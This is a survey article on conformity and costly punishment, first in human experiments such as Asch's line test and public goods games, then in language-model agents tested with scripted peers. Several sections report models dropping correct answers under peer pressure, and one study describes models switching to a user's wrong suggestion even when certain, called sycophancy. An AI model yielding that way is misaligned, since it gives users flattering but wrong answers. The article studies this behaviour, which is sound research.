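# Conformity and punishment of non-cooperators among language-model agents

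## Conformity and costly punishment in people, and how the experiments carry over to language models

Conformity means changing an answer or action toward what others in the group say or do. Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. Psychologists have measured conformity in the laboratory since the middle of the last century, and economists have measured costly punishment mostly since the 1990s. Researchers have recently run the same experiments on language models, with each model acting as one member of a group. The models often move toward what their peers say, and some give up part of their payoff to penalise members who do not cooperate, even though they are not instructed to do either. One explanation is that they learned both habits from human text. Knowing what the experiments measure in people helps in judging this and other explanations,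 because most of the designs come from human studies.

### Lines on a card

In the best-known conformity experiment, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) sat seven to nine college men in a classroom and had them say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was easy, and people doing it without pressure erred less than 1 percent of the time. Only one man in each group was a real subject. Asch had coached the others, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the subject's turn came.

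Across 123 subjects, 36.8 percent of the answers on those 12 critical trials followed the majority. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, while a few yielded nearly every time. Popular retellings tend to omit that close to two-thirds of the answers did not follow the majority.

The variations on the experiment are at least as useful as the average error rate. Subjects erred 3.6 percent of the time with one opponent, 13.6 percent with two, and 31.8 percent with three, but fifteen opponents caused no more errors than three. One truthful partner cut the errors to a quarter of their usual rate. An agent that conforms the way people do should therefore match this pattern as well as the average. Its errors should rise steeply with the first few opponents, hardly change as more are added, and fall sharply when a single dissenter is present.

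The basic result has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent, which fell to 25 percent when they paid subjects for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications, in which the average error rate was 25 percent. A reasonable human benchmark for an easy task with a unanimous majority is therefore an error rate between a quarter and a third.

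Asch interviewed every subject afterwards, and those who had yielded gave several reasons. Some had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they had to hide. Others went along so as "not to spoil your results", which was more about obliging the experimenter than following the group.

In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, drew the distinction that psychologists still use between informational and normative conformity. Informational conformity is following others because they may know better. Normative conformity is following others to gain approval or avoid disapproval. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person can say something they disbelieve in order to fit in, or accept an opponent's word as evidence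 without wanting to please him.

To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard kept the majority's wrong answers the same and changed the social setting. Some students judged lines face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. A third set also sat behind partitions but learned that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Out of 24 critical judgments, students made an average of 7.08 errors that followed the majority when face to face, 5.92 behind partitions, and 12.47 when their groups competed for tickets.

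The last figure is surprising because the prize rewarded accuracy, yet errors doubled. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the other members, while none of those behind partitions without a prize did. The samples were small, with 13 to 15 students per condition. Many of the students behind partitions also never understood that they were anonymous, so even the 5.92 figure probably partly reflects a wish to fit in. Face-to-face errors dropped to 2.52 when students first wrote down their own answer on a sheet that they signed and handed in.

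Later researchers have mostly separated the two kinds by comparing public answers with private ones, on the theory that only the informational part affects a private answer. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* objects that experimenters usually compare different people in the two conditions, which makes the comparison less sensitive, and that it is odd for one subject to answer privately while everyone else answers publicly. Researchers can avoid the first problem with a language model by asking the same model the same question both ways. It is much less clear whether "private" means anything to a system that only receives text.

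### The public goods game, with numbers

Experiments on punishment need behavior that participants might want to punish. Economists usually create it with a social dilemma, in which each member of a group gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if everyone cooperates. The most common version is the public goods game, in which players pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally.

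Suppose there are four players with 20 points each, and every point in the pot returns 0.4 points to each of the four, whoever put it there. Then for each player

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

A player who contributes a point gets back only 0.4 points, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing. But each contributed point returns 1.6 points to the group as a whole. This dilemma exists whenever each player's return per contributed point is below 1 and that return times the number of players is above 1. A player who benefits from others' contributions without contributing is called a defector, or free-rider.

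The version of the game with punishment adds a second stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and may spend points to reduce someone else's payoff. Each point spent removes 3. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used these parameters, and several studies of language models have adopted the same or similar ones.

| Situation | Each cooperator | Each defector | Group total |
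|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The three then spend 3 points each on punishment | 21 | 17 | 80 |

In the last row, each of the three cooperators gives up 3 points to take 9 from the defector, whose total falls from 44 to 17. That is less than the 32 the defector would have earned by cooperating. The group as a whole now has 80 points, exactly what it would have had if nobody had contributed anything. Within a single round, punishment cancels the entire gain from cooperation, so it can benefit the group only by changing what people do later.

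Cooperators also have an incentive to free-ride on punishment, because punishing is itself a contribution to a public good. A cooperator who leaves the punishing to the other two keeps 24 points instead of 21, and the defector still drops to 26.

### What people do with the option

Purely selfish players would never punish in the final round or punish a stranger they will not meet again, so none of them would have to fear punishment in those cases. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this on 112 students over ten rounds with the same 20 points and the same return of 0.4. The terms of punishment differed, in that each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings and successive points cost the punisher more and more. The experimenters kept some groups together and reshuffled the others every round, so that a punisher in a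 reshuffled group would almost never meet the same person again.

Without punishment, contributions fell to an average of 1.9 points out of 20 by the last round in the reshuffled groups and 3.2 in the fixed ones. With punishment, they averaged 12.3 and 18.2. Players drew more punishment the further their contributions fell below what the others gave. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available, before anyone had used it, which suggests that a good part of the effect comes from the threat. The instructions used neutral terms throughout, with "project" for the pot and "assign points" for punish.

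People start out fairly generous, but their contributions decay over repeated rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute this decay to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people base their contributions on what others give but contribute slightly less, so the average keeps falling. Conditional cooperation is closely related to conformity, and researchers can't always distinguish the two from contributions alone.

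In these experiments the punisher is also a victim, so anger at a personal loss might fully explain the punishment. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ruled this out by letting an observer punish an offence that had not harmed them. Observers still spent their own money to punish, and they punished a defector more severely for exploiting a cooperator than when both players had defected. Many researchers read this third-party punishment as the clearest sign that people punish to enforce a norm rather than to take revenge.

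People also punish cooperators. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities and found antisocial punishment in every city. They counted any costly punishment of a player who had given as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and most severe in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, players punished generous members about as harshly as stingy ones. The most likely motive is revenge, because players who had just been punished became more likely to punish contributors, though Herrmann and colleagues also consider dislike of do-gooders a possible motive.

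With punishment available, players in Boston contributed 18 points on average and players in Athens 5.7. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish produced no significant rise in cooperation, whereas earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found one. The familiar finding that punishment sustains cooperation therefore applies to punishment of defectors, and a study of language models that counts punishments without reporting who received them leaves out the most informative part of the result.

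### Why theorists pair the two

Conformity and punishment are studied in different branches of social science, but evolutionary theorists have long treated them as linked. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 model that punishment can stabilise almost any custom. If enough members of a group penalise both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers, following the rule becomes each member's best policy, even if the rule is pointless or harmful rather than useful, like sharing food. The model explains how a custom lasts once it is common, but does not address whether the custom benefits anyone.

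Punishers still lose points by punishing, 3 in the example above. Joseph Henrich and Boyd later proposed that conformity could offset this loss. When nearly everyone cooperates, there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers earn almost as much as cooperators who never punish. They earn 3 points less in a round with a defector and the same in a round without one. Even a weak tendency to copy the majority can outweigh a disadvantage that small, so punishment and cooperation both stay common.

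The evidence is mostly against the idea that people punish in order to enforce conformity. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), participants played a two-person dilemma against a series of partners who cooperated in either 60 or 40 percent of rounds, depending on the condition. If punishment served conformity, a lone cooperator among defectors should be punished as much as a lone defector among cooperators. Participants did punish defection more when cooperation was the norm, as the conformity account predicts. But they punished cooperation far less when defection was the norm, and antisocial punishment (punishment of cooperators) rose when cooperators were in the majority, the reverse of what that account predicts.

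Even the findings that fit may have a more mundane explanation. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* points out that punishing one rare defector costs less than punishing many, so people may seem to single out unusual behaviour when they are only responding to the cost. On balance, the link between conformity and punishment looks solid as a theory of how groups hold together over generations, but shaky as a description of how individuals think. Language models might therefore acquire one behaviour without the other.

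David Rand's social heuristics hypothesis has influenced the work with models more directly. A social heuristic is a simple rule for social behaviour, such as "follow the majority", that a person uses without working out its payoff. On Rand's account, people learn such rules in daily life, where they meet the same people repeatedly and others tend to return their cooperation. They then carry the rules into unfamiliar settings, including one-off games in which the rules lose money, though they may override the rules if they have time to think. Experimenters have tested this by rushing people to see whether they become more cooperative, with conflicting results. The hypothesis is attractive for language models because it explains behaviour that goes against one's own payoff without assuming that anyone calculated anything.

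### From subjects to agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so to turn it into an agent, a researcher writes a program around it. The program writes a prompt containing the model's role, the rules, what happened in earlier rounds and the actions now available. It then reads an action from the model's reply, works out the result and adds it to the next prompt. The agent's only memory of earlier rounds is what the program copies into the prompt.

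In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), for example, four agents play the game described above for ten rounds, with 20 points each and a return of 0.4. Each agent can spend up to 10 points on punishing each of the others, and every point spent removes 3 from the target. Each agent gets a short persona and a memory of five rounds, and must answer in a fixed format. Asch's design is even easier to convert, because a few lines of text reporting the others' answers can replace the confederates. The text version loses nearly everything that made the original uncomfortable, such as seeing the others' faces and reactions and expecting to meet them again.

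Giving language models the same game as people does not guarantee the same behaviour. In Bin Tareaf's tests of open models, first-round contributions matched human data for eight of eleven models, but none matched the level where people end up. Listing two actions in the opposite order, which changes nothing about the game, lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same public goods game on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds, whereas human contributions decline. In people, punishment proves useful by stopping that decline. If a group of agents never declines, punishment has much less to prevent, and a flat result is little evidence of whether it works.

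A model's habits could come from different stages of its training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text, piece by piece. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not very good at following requests. Post-training is everything after that, including instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that score well with human raters or automatic checks. A reasoning model has gone through reinforcement learning that teaches it to work through a problem at length before answering. A habit that already appears in a base model cannot have come from post-training, but one that appears only afterwards may be new, or the base model may have had it and been unable to show it because it could not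 yet follow the rules of the game.

### Four meanings of "without being told to"

Researchers often report that agents conformed or punished without anyone telling them to. This claim can mean at least four things, some of which show much more than others.

- No instruction to conform or punish. The prompt does not tell the agent to agree with its peers or to penalise anyone. This is the least demanding sense.
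- No stated goal. The prompt does not say what the agent should try to achieve, such as earning as many points as possible or helping the group do well. An agent with orders to raise the group's total may punish simply as a means to that end.
- No stated payoffs. The prompt gives no numbers. Once it says that 1 point removes 3, a capable model can work out for itself that a defector who expects to lose 27 points will think again.
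- No punishment option on the menu. The agent has to come up with a penalty on its own, for instance by shunning a member or denouncing it in a message to the others. An option on a list is already a hint that somebody might want to use it.

A study can satisfy any one of these and fail the rest. The last applies only to punishment, since an agent needs no special option to agree with its peers. The classic human experiments don't satisfy all of them either. Asch's subjects were not told to conform and had no money at stake, but they had the stated goal of picking the matching line. Fehr and Gächter never told anyone to punish and worded their instructions carefully, but they gave every subject a table of prices for punishment points and a screen for assigning them. The prompt for Bin Tareaf's agents likewise spells out the payoffs and lists the option to punish, and in the variants with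 a self-interested or prosocial persona it comes close to supplying a goal as well. If such an agent pays to punish a free-rider, it does so without being told only in the sense that nobody ordered it to.

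## How often a model abandons a right answer for a unanimous wrong one

The language-model version of Asch's experiment needs only two prompts per question. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, follow a typical procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question alone. The researchers discard the question if the answer is wrong.
2. In a new conversation, the model gets the same question followed by the answers of seven "participants", who all pick the same wrong option. The researchers wrote these answers in advance.
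3. The prompt tells the model that it is its turn, and the model answers again.

In one item, a student proposes that a plant's mass grows in proportion to its daily light, and the question is how to classify the proposal. The right answer is "as a hypothesis", but all seven participants choose "as a theory". The conformity rate is the share of trials on which the model goes along with them:

conformity rate = trials answered with the group's wrong answer ÷ all trials on questions the model got right alone

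A switch to a third option counts only in the denominator, so the rate measures switches to the group's answer rather than errors in general. The only goal stated in the prompt is to choose the correct option, so a model that conforms acts against that goal.

Scripted participants can't argue or change their minds, but they put the same pressure on every model. A live agent's answer would also reach the model as text.

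### The first systematic results

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2024) reports the first systematic test on Asch's pattern, though researchers had already noticed agents drifting into agreement. One to nine confederates answered before each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, the usual measure of its size). All four models conformed to some degree, on matters of opinion as well as fact, and the base versions conformed more than the instruction-tuned ones. As a control, the confederates gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead of a shared one. The random answers hardly affected the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, so the loss of accuracy came from the confederates' agreement and not from the dialogue format.

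Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 tended to conform more in subjects where it scored lower (correlation −0.78).

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, January 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning questions with six scripted peers. Its conformity rate counts every right answer that turns wrong, whether or not the new answer matches the peers', so it runs slightly higher than the rate defined above. When the peers were unanimously wrong, GPT-4o changed 24.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, and Llama 3.1 405B changed 10.0 percent. The rate was 95.3 percent for Qwen2 7B and 28.9 percent for Qwen2 72B.

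BenchForm also includes two protocols in which the peers answer several questions before the one being tested. In the "trust" protocol they get the earlier questions right and the last one wrong, and in the "doubt" protocol they do the reverse. Five leading models averaged conformity rates of 31.3 percent under trust and 47.2 percent under doubt, compared with 23.5 percent without the earlier questions. The doubt figure isn't really a measure of conformity, though, because a model that abandons a right answer when its peers give that same answer is moving away from the group.

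Weng and colleagues asked the models why they had yielded, as Asch had asked his subjects. Llama 3 70B's explanations cited the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's did so in 7 of 260. A model's own explanation is therefore a poor way to detect conformity.

### Size, task and difficulty

In September 2026, Soffer and colleagues reported an average conformity rate of 13.3 percent for twelve open models on nine tasks, well below the quarter to a third that people show in Asch's line-judgment test. Llama 3.2 3B reached 40.8 percent, and no other model exceeded 16.9 percent.

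Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found much higher rates with only four peers. The 23 open models they tested abandoned 22.8 percent of their right answers on MMLU, 54.8 percent on GPQA (hard science questions) and 71.0 percent on SimpleQA (questions about obscure facts, with no answer options). Individual models ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 percent on MMLU alone. A single conformity rate is therefore not very meaningful, since the choice of questions can more than triple it.

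Some of these right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to defend. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

The models averaged 36.9 percent on GPQA, which makes *k*, the share of questions they knew, about 16 percent. The other 21 points, more than half of their right answers, would then be lucky guesses. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only the answers that the models had kept after a single peer gave a wrong one, the conformity rate fell to 14.7 percent on MMLU and 34.4 percent on GPQA. These figures are probably a little low, because this filter also removes answers the models knew but gave up easily.

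Larger models conform less, mostly because they know more. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, conformity averaged 27.8 percent in the two smallest models and 7.1 percent in the four with at least 27 billion parameters. But across Hussain and Nielbo's models, all of which had at least 14 billion parameters, conformity on MMLU was lower in more accurate models (correlation −0.64) and almost unrelated to the number of parameters in use (0.01).

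Conformity on Asch's own task depends heavily on a model's ability, and the task is much harder for small models than for people. Soffer and colleagues drew the lines as rows of equals signs, and models of up to 4 billion parameters picked the right one only 48 percent of the time when alone. Five of the twelve models conformed more often on this task than Asch's subjects did, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

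### Frontier models and answers close to their own

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026), Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked only a few questions but repeated each one many times. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it favoured. For "the ___ destruction of the rainforest", GPT-6 Luna's most frequent choice was "relentless".

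The model then chose between two candidate words, with two fillers as further options, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that *n* other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. The measure is

conformity shift = share choosing the group's word with *n* participants − share choosing it alone

With ten participants, the average shift depended heavily on which word the group backed against the model's favourite.

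| The group's word | Shift with ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often gives by itself | 49 points |
| A word it never gave, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never gave, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never gave, far in meaning | 0 points |

All six models followed this pattern. For words they already used, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

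*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) found a similar effect with a single peer. Models changed their answer 48 percent of the time when the peer backed the model's second choice, and 29 percent when it backed the option the model considered least likely.

The frontier result supports only a limited conclusion because it comes from ten sentences. Several words can also fit a blank equally well, so a model that swaps one for another hasn't necessarily abandoned a right answer. The most informative finding is that ten unanimous participants never moved these models to a word that changed the meaning of the sentence, whereas Asch's subjects accepted lines that were plainly wrong.

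### Group size and the missing ally

As in people, conformity rises with the first few opponents and then levels off. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests on MMLU, the conformity rate rose from 11.2 percent with one wrong peer to 22.8 percent with four. In the frontier models, the average shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten.

Unlike people, models do not conform less on average when they have an ally. When Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven participants give the right answer, the average conformity rate barely changed, from 13.3 to 14.1 percent. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more.

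The smallest models seem to respond to how many peers support each answer. They still conformed 25.2 percent of the time with two allies, but this fell to 15.2 percent with three and 3.5 percent with four, at which point the allies outnumbered the wrong peers.

An ally had a larger effect in Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, where a single correct voice lowered the conformity rate from 22.8 to 15.3 percent on MMLU and from 71.0 to 54.9 percent on SimpleQA. Their groups were smaller, so one voice made up a larger share of the group, and they tested no very small models. Even so, the rate fell by about a third at best, compared with three-quarters for Asch's subjects.

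### Yielding when unsure

The effect of difficulty suggests that models follow the group when they are unsure. Zhu and colleagues checked this using the probability a model assigned to its answer before seeing any peers' answers. This probability was clearly higher on questions where the model never conformed than on the rest.

The most detailed figures come from May 2026, when Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested seven models. Here the pressure came from a user suggesting another answer, with no peers involved. They asked the open models each question 100 times and GPT-5.4 50 times, then measured how far the answers spread using entropy:

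*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

where *p*(*a*) is the share of samples that gave answer *a*. Entropy is 0 when every sample agrees and 2 bits when the samples split evenly over four options. The user then proposed a new, randomly chosen wrong option, and the model decided whether to switch.

| Questions | Switched when certain (*H* = 0) | Switched when uncertain (*H* > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
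| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |

Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, switching to the wrong answer on 7.0 percent of the economics questions when it was certain and 77.2 percent when it was uncertain. Its overall rate on those questions was 9.9 percent, which implies that only about 4 percent of them fell in the uncertain group, so the 77.2 percent is based on a few dozen cases. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5 percent of the time when certain and 21.9 percent when uncertain.

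Guo and colleagues call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy", meaning agreement that serves only to please the user. That label is strong, because a model can give the same answer 100 times and still treat a user's objection as evidence that it is wrong. Still, uncertainty explains only part of the switching, since models that always gave the same answer when asked alone switched on more than a quarter of the diagnosis questions.

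Hussain and Nielbo found a similar pattern with peers. Models conformed most when they were least able to check an answer. On SimpleQA, they gave up 77.5 percent of their right answers when the answer was a number and 59.8 percent when it was a person's name. This looks like informational conformity, but the results don't show whether the models respond to the peers as peers or only to a repeated answer.

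### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the participants. In the simplest version, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and gave every participant a meaningless label, Blue or Green. The model conformed 16.4 percent of the time when the wrong majority was Blue, 4.2 percent when it was Green, and 13.3 percent when there were no labels. The gap was much larger among people in the 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues used as their template, who conformed 58 percent of the time with their own group and 8 percent with the other.

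Models followed wrong peers 17.4 percent of the time when the peers were labelled "AI assistant" and 11.8 percent when they were labelled "human participant". The rate for peers labelled human does not differ reliably from the rate for unlabelled peers. Developers may have trained their models to give weight to human input, or the models may treat unlabelled participants in a study as human.

Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when a member of the other group gave the right answer. Averaged over the different kinds of label, the rate rose from 16.7 percent to 21.4 percent. Claims of credibility had an even larger effect. When the prompt described both the model and the wrong majority as safety-certified, the rate was 23.5 percent, and it rose to 35.8 percent when an uncertified agent gave the right answer.

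In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), giving one of six unanimous wrong peers a title such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers that turned wrong only from 62.9 to 65.0 percent. The paper reports a much larger effect, nearly 30 points, as the number of titled peers grew from one to five. But the untitled peers always backed the opposite answer, so each additional titled peer also added a vote for the titled peers' answer, and majority size could account for much of the rise.

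### Remedies and what they cost

A model that ignored its peers would have a conformity rate of zero, but its peers could never correct its mistakes. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measure both resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it replaces when its peers unanimously give the right one.

Qu and colleagues argue that models are easier to mislead than to correct. In their four small models, six wrong peers raised harmful changes from 15.6 to 62.9 percent, while six correct peers raised helpful changes only from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. However, the baselines come from groups in which three of the six peers gave the right answer, so helpful changes had less room to rise. Hussain and Nielbo's models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones (59.6 versus 22.8 percent on MMLU). The asymmetry therefore seems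 to depend on the models and the baseline.

Zhu and colleagues proposed two remedies, both of which reduced conformity in their tests. Devil's Advocate adds a participant who gives a different wrong answer, and Question Distillation replaces the list of answers with a one-sentence summary. Weng and colleagues tried both a system prompt that encourages independent thinking and a request to double-check the answer. Under the trust protocol, the double-check request lowered Llama 3 70B's conformity rate from 44.4 to 22.8 percent but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5 to 45.0 percent.

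Hussain and Nielbo then ran single-prompt versions of all four, along with a request to reason step by step before answering. The table gives the changes on MMLU in percentage points.

| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Independent persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Double-checking | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

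The first four instructions make the model less likely to change its answer, whether its peers are wrong or right. Hussain and Nielbo wrote a fifth to avoid this, telling the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name, but it raised resistance to wrong peers by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity to right ones by 10.7. This is probably because right and wrong peers look identical in the prompt, so no instruction about how much to trust them can separate the two. Devil's Advocate probably does much less than a correct dissenter because it adds a second wrong answer, which doesn't support the right one.

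Reasoning is more promising because it can supply evidence that did not come from the group. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, it cut the average rate from 13.3 to 6.7 percent and removed most of the effect of group labels. In Qu and colleagues' tests, it cut harmful answer changes from 63.9 to 36.5 percent when peers were wrong, but it also made models less willing to accept a correction, possibly because the model's first chain of reasoning stayed in the conversation, so a model that had reasoned its way to a wrong answer tended to stick with it.

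The benefit of reasoning first depends on whether the model can work out the answer. In MMLU's mathematics and physical science subjects, reasoning first raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that rely on recall, it changed neither meaningfully. On GPQA, where these models seldom complete a correct derivation, it raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0, a trade-off similar to that of the other remedies.

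## Whether the model responds to peers or only to repeated text

A prompt that lists the same wrong answer from seven participants shows the model that all seven disagree with it, but also repeats that answer seven times. Most conformity experiments vary the number of participants and the number of repetitions together, so a model could score as a conformist even if who gave the answers had no effect on it.

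In-context copying is a plausible rival explanation for apparent conformity. Text is repetitive, so a name that has come up five times in a document is likely to come up again. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for raising the probability of anything that has already appeared. A model with this tendency would become more likely to give an answer it had just read seven times, whether or not any peer had given it.

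Repetition can also influence people's judgments. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 1977 study in which students, with no group present, rated statements as truer when they had seen them in an earlier session.

### Taking the speakers out

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, July 2026) tests whether models respond to peers or only to repeated text by removing the peers and keeping their answer. The study used six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read six inserted lines, and answered again. In the speaker-free version, the lines repeated "The answer is B" under a heading that mentioned nobody. Other versions attributed the same answer to numbered persons, to chatty peers with names, or to a panel of expert professors. The inserted answer was always whichever wrong option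 the model had rated most likely.

| Text inserted between the two answers | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Hu and Qu call the 66.5 percent the speaker-free floor and argue that only the part of a conformity rate above it can count as a response to the speakers.

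An invented example shows the subtraction. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right alone. When asked to double-check, it changes 10 of those answers to wrong ones. It changes 50 after reading a wrong answer with no speaker, and 60 after reading the same answer from six peers. An ordinary conformity study would report a rate of 60 percent, but

speaker increment = rate with speakers − rate without speakers = 60 − 50 = 10 points

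Of the 60 changed answers, 10 reflect the model's general unsteadiness, 40 the asserted answer, and only 10 the peers.

In the real data, the expert panel's increment is 12.9 points (79.4 − 66.5), so about 84 percent of the rate measured with experts remains without them, or 81 percent after subtracting the double-check rate from both rates. The increment for numbered persons is negative, at −9.1 points. These are averages, and the differences between models are large.

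| Model | No speaker | Numbered persons | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 62.1% | 42.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 73.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% |

Even the bare label "Person 1" adds 7 to 9 points to the floor in Gemma and Llama and subtracts 31 points in the largest Qwen model. A model that only copied text would not respond to the label, so the decreases are also evidence that the speaker matters. Models that show a decrease seem to give an answer less weight when it comes from an anonymous person than when it has no speaker.

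The floor probably includes some plain disruption. When the six speaker-free lines asserted the right answer, 25.7 percent of the models' right answers turned wrong, which neither copying nor conformity can explain. The open-ended version of the test has a similar weakness, because a simple request to double-check produced a rate of about 49 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for the lines with no speaker.

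Hu and Qu tested no large models. In the closest evidence, *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave models a draft with a wrong answer, attributed to a teammate, an unverified tool or nobody. GPT-4o-mini gave up 17, 16 and 18 of its 64 right answers, respectively, DeepSeek V3.2 gave up 10, 8 and 10 of 64, and Kimi K2.6 gave up 3, 3 and 6 of 70. The label made almost no difference here either, but the floor in the stronger models was far lower than 66.5 percent.

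### Why copying is too simple

Hu and Qu's controls suggest that the floor does not come from literal copying. Rewording each of the six lines left the rate at 65.9 percent, so the model does not need an exact string to repeat. The rate was only 15.2 percent when the lines asserted an option that did not exist, such as "E" when the choices ended at D. In a test on two of the models, introducing the same lines as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97.0 to 52.0 percent.

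The effect of the number of repetitions is even harder to explain by copying. In the same two models, a single line with no speaker changed 91.6 percent of right answers, while six identical lines changed 74.7 percent. Copying should instead grow stronger with repetition. When each line had a different named speaker, the rate rose from 51.3 percent with one speaker to 68.6 percent with three, then fell to 62.7 percent with six. Repetition alone therefore can't explain the rise in conformity with the first few opponents, at least in these models.

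Studies without a speaker-free version also suggest that models do more than copy repeated text. The frontier models Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested hardly ever moved toward a word far in meaning from their favourite, even when ten participants had chosen it, which would be odd if they were only copying. Hussain and Nielbo found that conformity on SimpleQA fell from 71.0 to 58.3 percent when peers claimed to be certain, and that peers who added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive.

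Soffer and colleagues kept the wrong answer fixed and changed only the participants' labels. Models followed the participants 16.4 percent of the time when the participants were labelled as the model's own family and 6.9 percent when they were labelled as GPT. The rate was 19.6 percent when they were labelled as safety-aligned and 6.2 percent when they were labelled as not safety-aligned. Repetition can't explain these gaps because the repeated answer was identical. But both comparisons are between labelled groups, so they don't show how many models would have switched with no speaker.

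The most likely explanation, which Hu and Qu favour, is that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and weigh it by its source when one is given. This is a crude kind of informational conformity, which does not require any concern for others' approval.

### A vote on fruit

Questions with right answers are a poor test of normative conformity because the others may know better. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) therefore used a question without one. In a simulated meeting, 20 participants decide by majority vote whether to display a banana or an apple in the room. Before voting, the model reads in its prompt that it privately prefers one fruit and that the people it consulted informally prefer the other.

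The conformity rate is the share of votes for the peers' fruit. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times and averaged over both fruits, in case a model simply liked bananas. They then changed a sentence or two of the prompt to vary the social setting:

- **Publicity.** The ballot is either named and visible to the whole group, or secret.
- **Evaluation.** The named vote either will or will not count in the model's performance review.
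- **Lasting relationships.** The people consulted are either regular teammates who will go on working with the model, or strangers it will not work with again.
- **Information.** The people consulted either have seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, or have not. This condition is a comparison, meant to produce informational conformity.

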